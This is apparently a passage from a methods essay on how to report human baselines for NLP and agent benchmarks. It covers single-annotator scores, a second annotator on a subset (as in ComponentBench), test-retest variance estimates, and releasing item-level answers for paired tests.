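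> The first author, who had not written the questions but knew how we generated the wrong endings, answered 100 of them and got 85 right (95% interval 77 to 91). The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from differences between people. The result shows that one informed person can reach this level. It does not estimate average human accuracy or an upper limit.

This description is about 70 words long and still needs a sentence on time and tools. It could go in a caption, but the row label needs to change too, because other researchers copy rows without their captions. The word "Expert" reached the BERT paper this way, and SuperGLUE reuses the human score on RTE that Nangia and Bowman measured for GLUE. "First author, 100 questions" is short enough to copy along with the score, and if the label is only "Human", readers may assume that the score describes people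 in general.

A reporting list may not change what researchers do. In 2022 the main language conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting was already improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards. They had no comparison group without the checklist, so the checklist may still have helped. Reviewers could make a reporting list more effective by asking for missing entries, which authors who kept notes could supply with almost no effort.

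### Cheap ways to learn more

A full description of a single-annotator baseline helps readers interpret the score, but it gives no evidence of how other people would perform. Getting that evidence requires a second person to answer at least some of the questions.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,910 short tasks on web pages, such as moving a slider or filtering a table of invoices. One annotator did every task twice, and the researchers used the attempt with fewer actions as the human reference. They wanted to know how efficiently AI agents work, so they compared the number of clicks, drags and keystrokes rather than accuracy.

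Because the reference came from one person, Guan and colleagues asked two more people to do 278 of the tasks under the same rules. They took one task for each available combination of component (such as a date picker) and software library, and matched the difficulty of the full set. They chose these tasks before collecting any new results. This matters because an author who chose them afterwards could favour tasks on which they had done well.

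Task by task, each person used about 1.05 times as many actions as the median of the other two. AI agents used between 1.27 and 3.02 times as many as the human median, counting only tasks the agents completed. People differed much less from each other than the agents differed from people, so a different annotator would have led to the same conclusion. Even so, Guan and colleagues call the recordings "practical successful references" and don't present them as the best a human could do.

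All three people completed all 278 tasks, which suggests that each would fail at most about 1% of similar tasks. They completed every task partly because the researchers had used the first annotator's attempts to find and repair broken ones.

Having a second person answer a subset of the questions is most useful when the gap between human and model is large, as it was here. Suppose a benchmark's author answers 1,000 questions and a colleague answers 100 of the same ones. If exactly one of them is right on 15 of the shared questions, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of almost 8 points, so the colleague's answers would reveal a large difference but miss a small one. BERT's lead over SWAG's author was only 1.3 points, and a second annotator on 100 questions could not have shown whether it would hold against other people.

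The colleague's answers are useful even when the scores are too imprecise to compare. If both people independently give the same answer and it contradicts the label, the label is worth checking. A colleague who had no part in building the benchmark is better for this check, since two authors could share the same misreading.

When nobody else is available, for instance because the language is rare or the questions are secret, the author can take the test again after a few weeks. Let $p_i$ be the author's chance of getting question $i$ right on any one attempt. The chance that the result changes between two independent attempts is $2p_i(1-p_i)$. If $f$ is the share of $N$ questions on which the result changes, then on average

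$$\frac{f}{2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i).$$

The right-hand side is the part of the variance that comes from the author's inconsistency. On the invented benchmark, the author scored 85 out of 100, so each answer has a variance of $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$. If 10 results change on the second attempt, inconsistency accounts for 0.05 of this, and lasting differences between questions account for the other 0.0775. Averaging the two attempts halves only the variance from inconsistency, so the margin of error for the author's own accuracy falls from 7.0 points to 6.3, a small improvement for answering 100 questions again. The second attempt is more useful for estimating how much of the variance comes from slips and guesses, which here is about 40%. This will be an underestimate if the author remembers some of the earlier answers.

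The author should report both attempts or their average. Counting a question as correct if either attempt was right would raise the score from 85 to about 90 in this example. Guan and colleagues could reasonably keep the better of two attempts because they wanted an efficient route through each task, but doing so for an accuracy score would give the human a hidden advantage over any model that gets one try.

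Releasing the answers to individual questions takes the least work, because the author already has them. Declerck and colleagues recommend it so that others can recalculate the human score under a different metric or compare the best and worst annotators. Kang and colleagues plan to release all 35,136 responses from their experiments. With the five SWAG workers' separate answers, a reader could find the questions that most of them missed and check whether the labels are wrong.

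Authors who want to keep their questions private can still release a list of item numbers marked "right" or "wrong" for the human and for every model, which reveals neither the questions nor the labels. Readers could then run an exact paired test. For HUME's Arabic sentiment task, that test would show whether the annotator's lead over the best embedding model was statistically significant.
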